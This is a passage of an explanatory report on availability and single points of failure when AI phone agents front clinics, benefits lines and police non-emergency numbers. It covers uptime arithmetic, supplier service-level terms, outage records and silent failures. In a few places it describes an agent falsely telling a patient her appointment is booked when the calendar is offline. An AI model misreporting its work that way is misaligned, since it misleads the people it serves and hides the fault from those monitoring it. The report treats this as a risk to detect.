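# Availability and single points of failure when AI agents control access to essential services

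## What is an AI front door, and when does a service depend on it?

An AI front door is an AI agent that takes a person's first call or message to a service and decides what happens next. It may answer a question, book an appointment, point the caller to a website or pass the call to staff. Clinics, benefits offices and police forces put such agents on their phone lines in 2025 and 2026, usually because they had more callers than staff could answer. GP practices (family doctors) in England took 29.2 million phone calls in February 2026, according to NHS England (2026).

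A clinic that buys one of these agents should ask whether patients can reach it, as well as whether its answers are right. Even an agent that would answer every question correctly leaves people without care, money or help if they can't get through. Kyra Assibey-Bonsu, a freelance audio producer in Brooklyn, couldn't get through to the New York Labor Department when she phoned about unemployment benefits in December 2024. According to New York Focus' *Does anyone answer New York’s unemployment hotline?* (2025), she called at almost every hour of the working day and kept getting a recording about a shortage of staff. She reached a person only after her state legislator's office stepped in. Her first payment came in April, and until then she lived partly on her retirement savings. Failed uploads and slow faxes caused some of the delay. The phone line lacked staff rather than working software,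 but a broken AI agent would have left her in much the same position.

### One call, from dialling to booking

Suppose a patient phones her clinic at eight in the morning for an appointment, and an AI agent picks up.

The phone network has to deliver the call first. A clinic with an AI receptionist either diverts its number to the supplier or ports it, which means moving the number to the supplier or the supplier's carrier. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026), a policy statement for GP practices, covers both arrangements and warns practices to think carefully before porting a number to anyone but their contracted phone supplier. If the call isn't delivered, the patient hears a dead line or endless ringing. A clinic that diverted its number may be able to return calls to its desk phones by cancelling the divert, but one that ported it probably has to wait for another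 company to act.

Next, speech recognition turns the patient's voice into text. It may fail to recognise her words at all, so that she hears "Sorry, I didn't catch that" until she gives up, or it may mishear her, so that the agent carries on with the wrong words. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which handles benefits, published a description of its own voice system in December 2025. It lists mishearing as the main risk, because the caller can get the wrong information or the wrong team. DWP puts speech recognition success at 97%, on lines that carry about a million calls a month. DWP does not say what it counts, but if that rate applied to whole calls, recognition would fail on about 30,000 calls a month.

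The text then goes to a language model, along with the conversation so far and a list of tools the model can use. The model produces either a reply, which a speech generator reads aloud, or a request to one of the tools. DWP's system uses an older design, in which software sorts the caller's sentence into one of a set of known reasons for calling and plays a matching audio file. If this stage fails, the caller hears silence. In tests for *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial that builds an AI hospital receptionist, the typical caller would wait about one second for a reply, made up of roughly 0.4 seconds for speech recognition, just under half a second for the language model to start and 0.2 seconds for the speech generator. In one set-up the model took 4.3 seconds to start on its first request, long enough for many people to think the call had dropped.

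The agent has to check the patient's identity before it can access her record. DWP's platform asks a security question and sends the answer to a separate system, which returns only yes or no. If that system goes down, the agent can still give out opening hours but can't do anything with individual cases.

Booking also depends on the clinic's calendar, which is separate from the language model. The tutorial's receptionist handles such work through five tools, including one to check free slots and one to schedule an appointment. If the calendar is offline, the agent can converse fluently with the patient but cannot book her an appointment, and it might still tell her that she has one. That would be a silent failure, one that monitoring does not show because the system still responds, though it does not help the person. Such failures would be harder to spot if the practice and its phone supplier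 could no longer see how many people were calling, which NHS England's statement says may happen once an AI receptionist sits in front of the phone system.

The last step is the handover to staff. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes how Amazon Connect Health, a phone agent for clinics, transfers callers who are frustrated, have an urgent concern or ask for a person. A link to Epic, a widely used patient-record system, gives staff the information the caller has already provided. If the link fails, the caller has to repeat it. If the transfer fails, the call drops or the caller ends up in a queue that nobody is answering.

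In DWP's system, the software that runs the conversation also issues the instruction to transfer the call to a human. If that software crashes, the caller loses both the AI agent and the route to a human, unless someone has set up the phone network to redirect the call on its own.

Engineers have standard terms for most of this, and the table ties each one to the patient's call.

| Term | Meaning | In this call |
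|---|---|---|
| Essential service | A service whose loss can quickly cost a person health, safety, income or a home | The clinic, since the patient may need treatment this week |
| Availability | The share of time, or of attempts, in which a system does what its users need | The share of the morning's callers who get an appointment, or a person who can arrange one |
| Single point of failure | A part whose failure alone stops the whole service | The carrier that now holds the clinic's only phone number |
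| Redundancy | Having more than one part able to do the same job | Two speech recognition services, either of which can handle the call |
| Failover | Switching to a backup part when the main one fails | The phone network rings the reception desk if the agent does not pick up |
| Common-cause failure | One event that disables several parts meant to back each other up | A cloud outage that stops both speech recognition services |
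| Graceful degradation | Losing some functions in a planned order while the most important ones keep working | With the calendar offline, the agent still transfers urgent calls and takes callback numbers |
| Fallback route | Another way to reach the service when the AI front door fails | A staffed second number, or the clinic's front desk |

Low availability in benefits offices long predates AI. The Kansas Department of Labor ran on 1970s technology when the pandemic hit, and that system was available only 65% of the time, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The AI-enabled replacement runs around the clock, so a new system can also greatly improve availability.

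### Assisting and gating

An agent assists access to a service if people can also reach the service without it, and gates access if they cannot or do not know how. The way to tell which it does is to ask who could still reach the service if the agent were removed, by what route and how soon.

The 911 centre in New Orleans uses an AI agent but does not depend on it. Tyler (2026) explains in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the agent answers only when every operator is busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a car crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is phoning about that crash, and any answer except yes, in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. Without the agent, everyone would wait in that queue, which would be longer because of the duplicate reports but would still lead to a dispatcher.

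San Diego County's non-emergency line is a harder case. GovTech reports that since 6 March 2026 a voice agent has answered and routed these calls, up to 400,000 a year, which used to go through the 911 dispatch centre. Emergency calls still go straight to trained staff, but the agent is now the normal way to report something like a smashed mailbox. If it fails, callers' access depends on whether the county can restore the old route, and how quickly.

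Operators often respond to such concerns by promising that callers can always ask for a person. DWP makes this promise, as does the Home Office in *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, which is about the UK police non-emergency number. The promise helps callers who dislike or confuse a working agent, but when the agent has stopped, callers have nobody to ask. This is why the test begins by removing the agent.

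It matters who is using the service, because the same agent can be optional for one person and the only way in for another. When the phone line fails, a patient with a car and a smartphone can walk in or fill in the online form, but a housebound patient without internet access has no other route. NHS England advises practices to keep other routes open for people who may struggle with automated systems, including disabled patients and those with language barriers or little digital confidence.

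A fallback route that looks adequate on paper tends to fail on how soon it can serve people. Suppose a clinic has two receptionists who spend four minutes on each call, so together they can take 30 calls an hour. If 90 patients ring at eight o'clock, an AI agent can answer them all at once, while the receptionists would reach the last one shortly before eleven. If the clinic let one receptionist go after the agent arrived, the other would not reach the last patient until nearly two in the afternoon. Losing that receptionist doubles the clinic's dependence on the agent, even though the agent itself is unchanged.

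In the week of 23 June 2025, about 42,400 people called New York's unemployment line, and about 15,200 of them spoke to a member of staff. More than 36,200 used the department's virtual agent, and some did both. The call centres averaged 344 employees in 2022 and 215 in 2024, a fall that New York Focus attributes partly to federal funding, which follows the number of claims. If the virtual agent had failed that week, staff could still have taken calls, but about 27,200 callers already did not speak to them. The department's figures don't show how many of those people got what they needed from the virtual agent.

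### What is in use

Announcements in this field run well ahead of working systems, so it helps to keep the two apart.

Temple Health in Philadelphia has used Amazon's agent since June 2026 to verify patients' identities on thousands of calls a week, and UC San Diego Health also uses it for verification. Verification is one step of the call described above. Amazon did not announce an agent that handles booking and prescription requests within a single conversation until 17 November 2026. In England, Wavenet sells GP practices a receptionist that answers every call, works through the practice's own questions and then submits the request or transfers the patient. At least one practice, in North Lincolnshire, has used an AI receptionist named Emma. A Sussex practice has trialled AI triage inside the NHS App, as Newton (2026) reported in July in *AI triage tool cuts GP phone queue by nearly a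 third*.

The largest live system in a benefits office here is DWP's, with a million calls a month. DWP's *Conversational AI Platform* (2026), a tender notice from 2 January, describes a successor contract worth an estimated £19.5 million before tax, running from July 2026 to July 2030. DWP considered dividing the work between several contracts but decided against it because it judged that splitting could cost too much to manage and add technical risk. That may well be right for delivery, but one supplier would then run the front door to a department that serves around 20 million people, and DWP's reasons for a single contract don't cover what callers would do if that supplier failed. In the United States, the Social Security Administration also has an AI agent on its phone line.

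Police and dispatch centres have adopted AI agents quickly, nearly always on non-emergency numbers. Besides San Diego County's, the live systems include one in Lake County, Indiana, which had handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). Fairfax County, Virginia, announced a test in August 2025 (Fairfax County, 2025), and an Oregon dispatch centre that serves 32 public safety agencies was testing an agent in April 2026, according to Norcross's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026). Salt Lake County's centre, which takes about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, planned to launch its agent on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's October report, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

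AI routing on the UK's 101 line is between trial and routine use. The line receives 20 million calls a year, of which about four million should go to councils or other bodies. In August 2026 the Home Office announced that an AI routing system had completed pilots in 15 police forces. Callers hear the system's interpretation of why they are calling and can reject it, and calls whose purpose is uncertain go straight to the police. Use will vary between forces, so callers can't tell from the national announcement whether the system will answer in their county.

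There is less to report on health and crisis helplines. The Independent reported that the Welsh Ambulance Service has soft-launched an online virtual agent that people can ask about symptoms. It is part of NHS 111, the health service for urgent problems that are not emergencies. *When AI Listens First* (2026) studies AI as the first point of contact for mental health lines, but it uses a mathematical model of a queue rather than a working service. Some software that already helps such lines does not control whether callers get through. Tech Matters' *Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes AI that drafts counsellors' records of their conversations. If it breaks, counsellors have more typing to do, but people in distress who ring the line still reach a counsellor.

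## How is availability calculated, and what does the figure leave out?

Engineers work out availability from two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a system runs before it breaks, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays broken:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF has to mean running time only. Some engineers measure it from the start of one failure to the start of the next, which includes the repair, so the formula would count the repair twice. In an example from QNX's *Terminology*, a glossary from a maker of operating systems, a system that runs for 1,000 hours and then takes one hour to recover is available for 1,000 of every 1,001 hours, or 99.9%. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) measures repair time from when the malfunction begins until users see normal behaviour again, which includes the time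 before anyone notices the fault.

A service with 99% availability is down for 87.6 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or more than three and a half days. At 99.9% it is down for 8.8 hours, about one working day, and at 99.99% for 53 minutes.

### When every part has to work

If a call needs several parts to work and they fail independently, the availability of the whole is the product of their availabilities. The figures below are invented, though the one for the language model matches the 99.5% target that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, set for customers who reserve capacity (*Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025).

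| Part of the call | Availability (invented) | Hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phone network | 99.99% | 0.9 |
| Hosting | 99.95% | 4.4 |
| Speech recognition | 99.9% | 8.8 |
| Language model | 99.5% | 43.8 |
| Identity check | 99.9% | 8.8 |
| Patient records | 99.9% | 8.8 |
| All six together | 99.14% | 75 |

Five of the six parts are fairly reliable on their own, but a patient who needs all six would find the service down for about 75 hours a year. The model causes more than half of that downtime. Raising the model's availability to 99.9% would cut the total to about 40 hours, while a perfect phone network would reduce it by less than one hour. Availability also depends on what the caller needs. A caller who only wants the opening hours doesn't need the identity check or the records, so the service would be down for her for about 58 hours a year.

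The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, and they often aren't. If a hosting outage also stops speech recognition, callers lose those hours once rather than twice. If every other failure happened during the model's outages, total downtime would be 43.8 hours. The true figure for these six parts would lie between 44 and 75 hours.

Google's engineers use a rule of thumb that Treynor and colleagues call the "rule of the extra 9", under which anything a service can't run without should fail at most a tenth as often as the service is allowed to. A clinic that wanted 99.9% availability would need 99.99% from each part, and only the phone network in the table meets that. The clinic could make the call depend on fewer parts or pay for backups. Backups help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests, because they can fail together.

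### Targets and error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running large services, sets reliability targets below 100%. Its practitioners set a service-level objective, which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as a target value or range for something they measure. A group of clinics might decide that 99.5% of calls each month should reach a working agent or a person within ten seconds. The error budget is the amount of failure the target allows, which for 20,000 calls a month would be 100 calls.

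The budget also settles arguments about when to change the software. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a practice in which developers may release new versions while some budget remains and must stop when it runs out. Treynor and colleagues exempt urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the overrun. An AI front door needs this rule because its operator can easily change it by rewording the model's instructions or moving to a newer model. If a change on the 3rd of the month used up 80 calls of the budget, the clinics would have 20 left and good reason to postpone the next change.

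Strict targets leave little time to react. Treynor and colleagues give the example of a service with a 99.99% target, which permits 53 minutes of downtime a year. Its five dependencies use up 26 of those minutes. They expect one full outage and three partial ones, which leaves about 17 minutes to deal with each: two to detect it, five for an engineer to start work and ten to fix it. A clinic that discovers an outage only by noticing an unusually quiet morning cannot meet such a target.

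Google's method for choosing an availability target suits essential services less well. For a service with $1 million in revenue, Google values a move from 99.9% to 99.99% at $900, and recommends it only if it costs less than that. A benefits office loses no revenue when claimants can't get through, and may pay out less that month. Google's method would give it little reason to invest in reliability, so it has to base its target on how much a delay harms the people waiting.

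### What suppliers promise

A service-level agreement is a contractual commitment to an availability target. Clinics mostly buy their agents from specialist companies, which rent language models from a few large suppliers. The suppliers' terms therefore limit what a specialist can safely promise.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed on 30 June 2026, sets monthly uptime at 99.5%, or 95% for certain models that Google designates for "shorter availability". In a 30-day month, those figures allow 3.6 and 36 hours of downtime. Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests return a server error for at least five minutes in a row. If 4% of requests failed all month, Google would record no downtime. But a phone call with ten exchanges needs at least ten requests, so about a third of calls would hit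 at least one error unless the agent's software retried the failed requests.

Amazon promises higher availability for its model service, at 99.9%. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (October 2023) averages availability over five-minute intervals and treats any interval without requests as 100% available. This raises the figure for a customer that closes at night. If a clinic is open for 220 of the 720 hours in a month and the model fails for the first 40 minutes after opening one Monday, availability over opening hours is 99.7%, but the contractual figure is 99.91%, so AWS owes nothing. The agreement also excludes failures from underlying software that causes "repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", which is close to the event a clinic would most want it to cover.

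The uptime OpenAI promises depends on what the customer pays for. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for requests sent at a premium price, including those to its GPT-6.2 models, and *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists the same figure for enterprises that buy capacity in advance. In mid-2026, OpenAI was still working towards a general service-level agreement, according to its help page *Is there an SLA for latency guarantees on the various engines?*

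Anthropic promises the least. Its default tier comes with "best-effort availability", and it no longer sells the tier that targeted 99.5%, according to Anthropic's *Service tiers*. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as available", with no warranty of uninterrupted use. Actual availability has sometimes been lower than all of these targets except Google's 95%. Anthropic reported about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April 2026, or some 20 hours of disruption, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

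These promises mostly don't cover slow replies, although on a phone line a slow reply can sound like no reply at all. Google Cloud offers customers who buy capacity in advance a speed target for three older Gemini models. The target covers the time from the first word fragment of the reply to the last, so it excludes the silence before the reply. OpenAI makes no speed commitment for GPT-6 Astra, even in its premium mode, according to the company's *Fast mode FAQ*.

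When Google or Amazon misses its availability target, the customer gets only a credit against future bills. Google's credits run from 10% to 50% of the month's charge for the service and Amazon's from 10% to 100%, and the customer has to claim them using its own logs as evidence. If an agent company spends $2,000 a month on a model that fails for a ten-hour working day, monthly uptime is 98.6% and the company is due a $500 credit under either contract. A clinic using the agent gets only what its own contract provides, and patients who couldn't get through get nothing. Anthropic's terms exclude consequential losses and cap liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months.

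A supplier can't reasonably be expected to insure every use of its model when it earns a few cents on a call and doesn't know whether a request comes from a clinic or a pizza shop. A clinic therefore can't treat the supplier's availability percentage as protection for its patients.

### The same percentage, very different outages

A service that fails for ten seconds at the top of every hour and one that fails for six hours at peak time once a quarter both have an availability of about 99.7%. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to show what a single figure conceals. For users of Google's office software, which the paper studies, the hourly failure is a minor nuisance because they can try again. It is worse on the phone, where ten seconds of failure may cut off a caller who then goes to the back of a queue, but the six-hour outage still does far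 more damage. The paper proposes calculating availability over windows of many lengths. A clinic could do something similar by publishing its worst hour and worst day next to its yearly figure.

An availability figure reflects how long an outage lasts but not when it happens. If 90 patients ring a clinic at 8 a.m., an outage from 8 to 9 a.m. affects all of them and one from 3 to 4 a.m. probably affects nobody, yet each lowers the year's availability by about a hundredth of a percentage point. Busy hours are also when a supplier is most likely to turn requests away. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the company's usage limits as maximums, "not guaranteed minimums". OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* offers capacity that stays available at peak demand, but as a separate purchase for enterprises. Google excludes errors caused by quotas from its uptime calculation, so an agent that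 reached its quota at 8:05 a.m. could be useless to patients while its contractual uptime stayed at 100%.

Counting requests instead of hours gives busy periods their proper weight, but an outage then looks smaller than it was when people give up after one try, and bigger when they redial 20 times. Mukherji (2021), an engineer at Pinterest, gave an example in which two of a user's three requests succeeded although the service was up for only a quarter of the time that user was active. Hauer and colleagues correct for this by calculating uptime separately for each user. They treat the service as down for that person from a failed request until the next one that works, and ignore long stretches of inactivity. This is an improvement, but a single request leaves no interval to count, so the measure misses people who try once and never come back, who on a benefits line may be the people who most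 needed help.

### Silent failure

All of these calculations depend on someone or something noticing that the service has failed, and in a silent failure the monitoring doesn't.

Computer scientists have studied a closely related problem called gray failure. Saarland University's *Lecture 5 Failures*, drawing on a 2017 paper by Huang and colleagues, defines it as a failure in which a component "appears to be working but is broken". Ryan Huang argued in a talk at NC State University that its key feature is differential observability, which means that some observers can see the fault and others can't. For example, a server may respond promptly to a monitoring program while failing the applications that depend on it. Huang's detection system, Panorama, therefore has components observe the parts they use. Hardware can fail in a similar way. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of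 equipment that kept running but far below its normal speed, including processors that ran at half speed for lack of power.

Monitoring can miss many faults in an AI agent that controls access to a service. A monitor might send the model a test question every minute and get a good answer each time, while the agent fails to understand callers with strong accents. Ordinary booking software usually shows an error when it can't reach the calendar, but an agent may falsely confirm the booking. That confirmation carries no server error, so it counts as a success under both Google's and Amazon's terms.

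Detection time can outweigh every other term in the formula. AWS's *Availability*, a guide for engineers, uses the example of a system that runs for 150 days between failures and takes an hour to recover, which makes its availability 99.97%. Suppose that in this example the system is an agent that fails by confirming appointments without booking them, and nobody notices for nine days, until patients start turning up. The repair still takes an hour, but availability for anyone trying to book is 94.3%. The agent company's log might well show 99.97%, or no failure at all.

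More test calls would help only a little. Hauer and colleagues report that Google tried for years, without success, to build artificial requests that fully represented real use. A clinic could learn more by comparing the appointments its agent confirmed each day with the new entries in its calendar, which should expose missing bookings. The clinic would still have to ask patients to find out whether the agent had sent them to a website they couldn't use.

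### Counting people who got what they needed

Hauer and colleagues reduce all availability measures to one fraction, good service divided by the total service that users demanded. For an essential service, it makes sense to count people in both halves:

successful access = people who got what they needed within a set time ÷ people who tried

Waiting time starts at a person's first attempt, so someone who gets through on the fourth day has waited four days. The time limit depends on the service, and might be a working day for a routine appointment and a few minutes for a crisis line. "People who tried" has to include those who heard an engaged tone or hung up, which means getting records from the phone company and linking repeat calls from the same number. The linking won't be perfect, since some people share a phone or withhold their number.

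Counting the people who got what they needed is harder. The clinic can check bookings against its calendar, but for other requests it would have to phone back a random sample of callers. A claimant who is correctly told she doesn't qualify can count as a success, but a call can't count as one just because it ended without complaint. New York's unemployment line already reports how many people called as well as how many calls they made, which is a good start on counting those who sought help but doesn't show how many got it.

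A hypothetical week at a clinic shows how much the usual measures can differ from this one. One thousand people phone once each, and nothing breaks. Sixty hang up. The agent handles 700 callers on its own, and 560 of them get what they need within a day. It transfers the other 240 to staff after a five-minute wait, and staff help 220 of them. Now suppose the clinic removes the transfer option, and the agent ends those 240 calls without helping anyone.

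| Measure | With transfers | Without transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 100% | 100% |
| Containment rate (calls the AI ends without passing the person to staff) | 70% | 94% |
| Abandonment (callers who hang up) | 6% | 6% |
| Average wait | 72 seconds | Almost none |
| Successful access | 78% | 56% |

The clinic has cut off 220 people whom its staff used to help, yet two of the four usual measures improved and the other two didn't get worse. Containment is the most misleading, because a manager who has to raise it can do so by making staff harder to reach. The average wait is misleading even in the first column, since the people who needed staff waited five minutes, but the 72-second average also includes callers who didn't wait at all. The dispute over the US Social Security Administration's phone figures is partly about whose waits to include in such an average.

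A breakdown by group can show gaps that the overall 78% hides. Suppose that 900 of the clinic's callers speak fluent English and 729 of them (81%) succeed, while only 51 of the other 100 do. Figures for small groups are less precise. With 100 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a single practice would need to pool several months of data or combine its data with that of neighbouring practices.

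Successful access falls when a clinic runs out of appointments, however well the agent works, so a low figure doesn't show that the agent failed. Engineers still need uptime for each part to find out what went wrong. The measure counts these shortages because the patient goes without an appointment either way. A more serious weakness is that a clinic measuring its own performance will be tempted to define what callers needed in a way that makes more calls count as successful, so someone outside the clinic should make at least some of the follow-up calls.

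## How often do AI services stop working, and why?

How often an AI front door loses its language model depends heavily on the model's supplier. Over the 90-day periods in the table below, Anthropic's model service lost 11 to 21 hours, while OpenAI's lost 13 to 78 minutes. These figures are for the suppliers' APIs (application programming interfaces), through which a clinic's agent sends its requests. The suppliers' own chatbots, ChatGPT and claude.ai, have separate figures, which are lower in every period.

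AI suppliers publish their uptime on status pages. OpenAI (2026) reported the figures up to March, and Anthropic (2026) reported those up to June and those for August. The April figure comes from Uptime Institute. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on 4 September.

| 90 days to | Supplier | API uptime | API hours lost | Chatbot uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
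| March 2026 | OpenAI | 99.99% | 0.2 | 99.91% |
| Late April 2026 | Anthropic | 99.05% | 20.5 | |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | 99.17% | 17.9 | 98.82% |
| 26 August 2026 | Anthropic | 99.46% | 11.7 | 99.36% |
| 4 September 2026 | Anthropic | 99.5% | 10.8 | 99.4% |
| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI | 99.94% | 1.3 | 99.64% |

Anthropic's API improved a good deal between April and September, but it was still down about eight times as long as OpenAI's.

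Counting incidents would give a different ranking. Pingoru, a website that tracks status pages, recorded 40 incidents across OpenAI's products in September 2026 (*OpenAI Outage History*, 2026) and nine for claude.ai (*Claude.ai Outage History*, 2026). Many incidents don't affect people using the model. One of OpenAI's in November affected billing for ChatGPT and adverts. OpenAI had at least one incident open for 58% of the hours in July, yet ChatGPT's uptime was 99.64% over the 90 days to 4 September, which include July.

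### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Many of the larger outages lasted two to three hours. An outage on 3 October 2025 took down Anthropic's chatbot, API and coding tool for more than two hours (Anthropic, *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*, 2025). On 18 November 2025 claude.ai was down for about three hours, which Anthropic blamed on an outside vendor (notice copied in IsDown, *Elevated errors on claude.ai*, 2025). ChatGPT had errors for about three hours on 4 February 2026 (IsDown, *ChatGPT Availability Impacted*, 2026). On 24 August 2026 several Claude models had errors for nearly three hours. On 3 September 2026 services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI failed within a few hours of each other.

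On Friday 13 November 2026, Anthropic began investigating a problem with Claude at 13:09 UTC (8:09 a.m. in New York) and declared it over at 15:38 UTC (10:38 a.m.) (Anthropic, 2026). A New York clinic whose agent ran only on Claude might have struggled with calls for most of the morning. It's hard to say how badly, because Anthropic described the problem as "degraded performance" and did not give the share of requests that failed.

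A fault at Microsoft had begun the day before and lasted just over 24 hours. It caused errors in many of the requests Claude sent to users' Microsoft 365 mail and calendars. An agent that booked appointments through that connection would have failed to make many of them.

### What the uptime figures leave out

Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* explains how Statuspage, its software for running status pages, turns outages into an uptime percentage. A major outage counts in full, a partial outage counts at 30% of its length, and "degraded performance", which includes slow replies, doesn't count. GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses the same weights on its own status page and calls the method industry standard, but some other status-page software counts partial outages in full. This makes it risky to compare two suppliers' uptime to the second decimal place.

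The 30% weight can make reported downtime much shorter than the outages themselves. Anthropic's API had 25 outages between July 2023 and August 2024, all of them partial, according to *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025). They lasted 28 hours in total, which the weighting reduces to a little over eight. If Anthropic's latest figures use this method, the 11.7 hours in the August row could represent anything from 11.7 hours of complete failure to 39 hours of partial failure. An affected clinic would have experienced the full length of each partial outage.

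Averaging also hides failures. OpenAI warns that its figures cover all customer tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers' experience may differ. If an agent uses a single model, all its calls could fail while the average barely changed.

The company that runs a status page decides when to declare an outage, and Atlassian's Statuspage lets it edit the record afterwards. An edit can be innocent, for example when an engineer forgot to close an incident, but the uptime figures are still self-reported. Atlassian recommends displaying them partly as a "sales tool".

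For a receptionist trying to work out why the phones have gone quiet, the delay in reporting an outage matters more than the uptime percentage. Anthropic dated the start of one incident to 20:00 UTC on 14 August 2026 but posted its first notice at 23:57. Earlier that day, an invalid security certificate had made Anthropic's status page unreachable, and it remained so for about three hours after the company acknowledged the problem.

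Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, is independent of the suppliers and often shows a failure before they announce it. Notebookcheck found that reports there rose before the official notices appeared on 3 September. Downdetector is less useful for tracking reliability over time. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes how Ookla, which owns Downdetector, counted the days when an AI service drew more than ten times its usual number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, those days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. But Claude had drawn almost no reports in early 2025, and a service that gains users quickly will collect more reports even if it fails no more often. ChatGPT's typical daily count nearly halved between April 2025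 and April 2026, which is better evidence of improvement because its use was growing.

### How long failures last, and at what time of day

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had publicly reported up to the end of August 2024. The data are old for this field, but no other study in this report covers several suppliers over such a long period.

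Incidents were frequent but mostly short. On average, a new one began every 5.6 days on OpenAI's API and every 5.2 days on Anthropic's. Half of OpenAI's ended within 1.2 hours and half of Anthropic's within 0.8 hours. Across all the services each company ran, 6% of OpenAI's incidents and 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day. Most incidents were not outages. OpenAI's API had no recorded outage on 93% of days, but on its worst day it was available only 81% of the time, even with partial outages counted as less than full ones.

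Incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. This pattern matches when people use these services for work. A San Francisco clinic would be open for nearly all of those hours, but in London it is then 4 p.m. to midnight, when most clinics are closing or closed. The same service could therefore be noticeably more reliable during opening hours for a London clinic than for a San Francisco one, even with the same annual uptime. If European use has grown since 2024, that advantage may have shrunk.

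Finding a fault can take longer than fixing it. When ChatGPT failed on 10 April 2024, users began reporting trouble at about 17:30 UTC and OpenAI started investigating at 17:56. Its engineers took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the fault, ten minutes to put a fix in place and seven more to confirm that it worked. During those first hours, a clinic waiting for news could not have learned when service would return, because OpenAI didn't know.

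Only about 6% of the incident reports came with a postmortem, the engineers' account of what went wrong. The public record therefore has much better information on how long AI service failures last than on what causes them. Most of what is known about the causes comes from two published studies by Microsoft engineers of the company's internal records.

### What breaks inside the service

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft platform between April and June 2025. The platform runs many models, including some that anyone can download. Inference means running a trained model to produce a reply. The inference engine is the software that does this on GPUs, the specialised chips that large models need.

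| Where the fault arose | Share of incidents | Common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processing capacity, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 20% | Badly configured deployments, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 16% | Missing or wrong headers (the technical labels sent with a request) |
| Operations | 4% | Problems during updates, misconfigured alerts |

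About 40% of the engine failures were timeouts, in which the software that sent a request stopped waiting for the answer after a set time. Sometimes the model finished its answer after the software in front of it had already returned an error. Microsoft's engineers reduced these failures partly by streaming the reply, or sending it piece by piece as the model produces it, so that the connection doesn't appear inactive. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. If a phone call takes ten requests and timeouts occur at random, the share of calls with at least one timeout would have fallen from 24% to 5%.

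Microsoft's monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents before customers reported them, but it did not automatically catch the other 41 serious incidents in the three months. Ranganathan and colleagues single out endpoints with little traffic, where a few failed requests may not trigger an alarm. An endpoint is the address to which a customer's software sends requests for a particular model. A small clinic's night line could easily rely on an endpoint like this.

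About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint. Microsoft contained these failures well, but a clinic whose agent uses the affected endpoint still loses its agent. Switching to another endpoint at the same supplier can help, because it will often be working. In one example, more requests succeeded after engineers moved traffic to a different endpoint.

A quarter of these incidents took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation in April 2025, and more than 49 hours in May. Incidents in the public reports that Chu and colleagues studied typically took about an hour. The two sets can't be compared directly, because Microsoft selected serious incidents and measured from when the fault began rather than when someone announced it. Even so, anyone who plans using only public status pages may underestimate how long an outage can last. In nearly half the cases, engineers took no action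 beyond monitoring.

These are shares of incidents on one company's platform. They don't measure how often a given customer was cut off, and a rare cause could still produce the longest incident.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is now mainly of historical interest. It compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than monitoring systems, found 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. AI repairs took about 70% longer on average (1.12 against 0.65, in arbitrary units because Microsoft keeps the real durations secret). At the time, 46% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted much of the monitoring from older kinds of software. Detection has probably improved since then, but the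 38.3% can't be compared directly with the 26% that monitoring missed in 2025, because the later figure covers only serious incidents.

In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed in depth, the model returned a bad reply without raising an error, or a content filter malfunctioned. In one case a faulty GPU made the model produce gibberish, so at least some silent failures come from broken hardware rather than the model's limits.

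### How a call comes to fail

**Scarce capacity and overload.** Each conversation takes up GPU memory because the engine stores intermediate results for everything said so far. When the memory is full, new requests wait. Callers hear longer silences, and then some requests time out. If the agent's software resends them, it adds to the overload. Exhausted capacity accounted for another 29% of engine failures in the 2025 Microsoft study.

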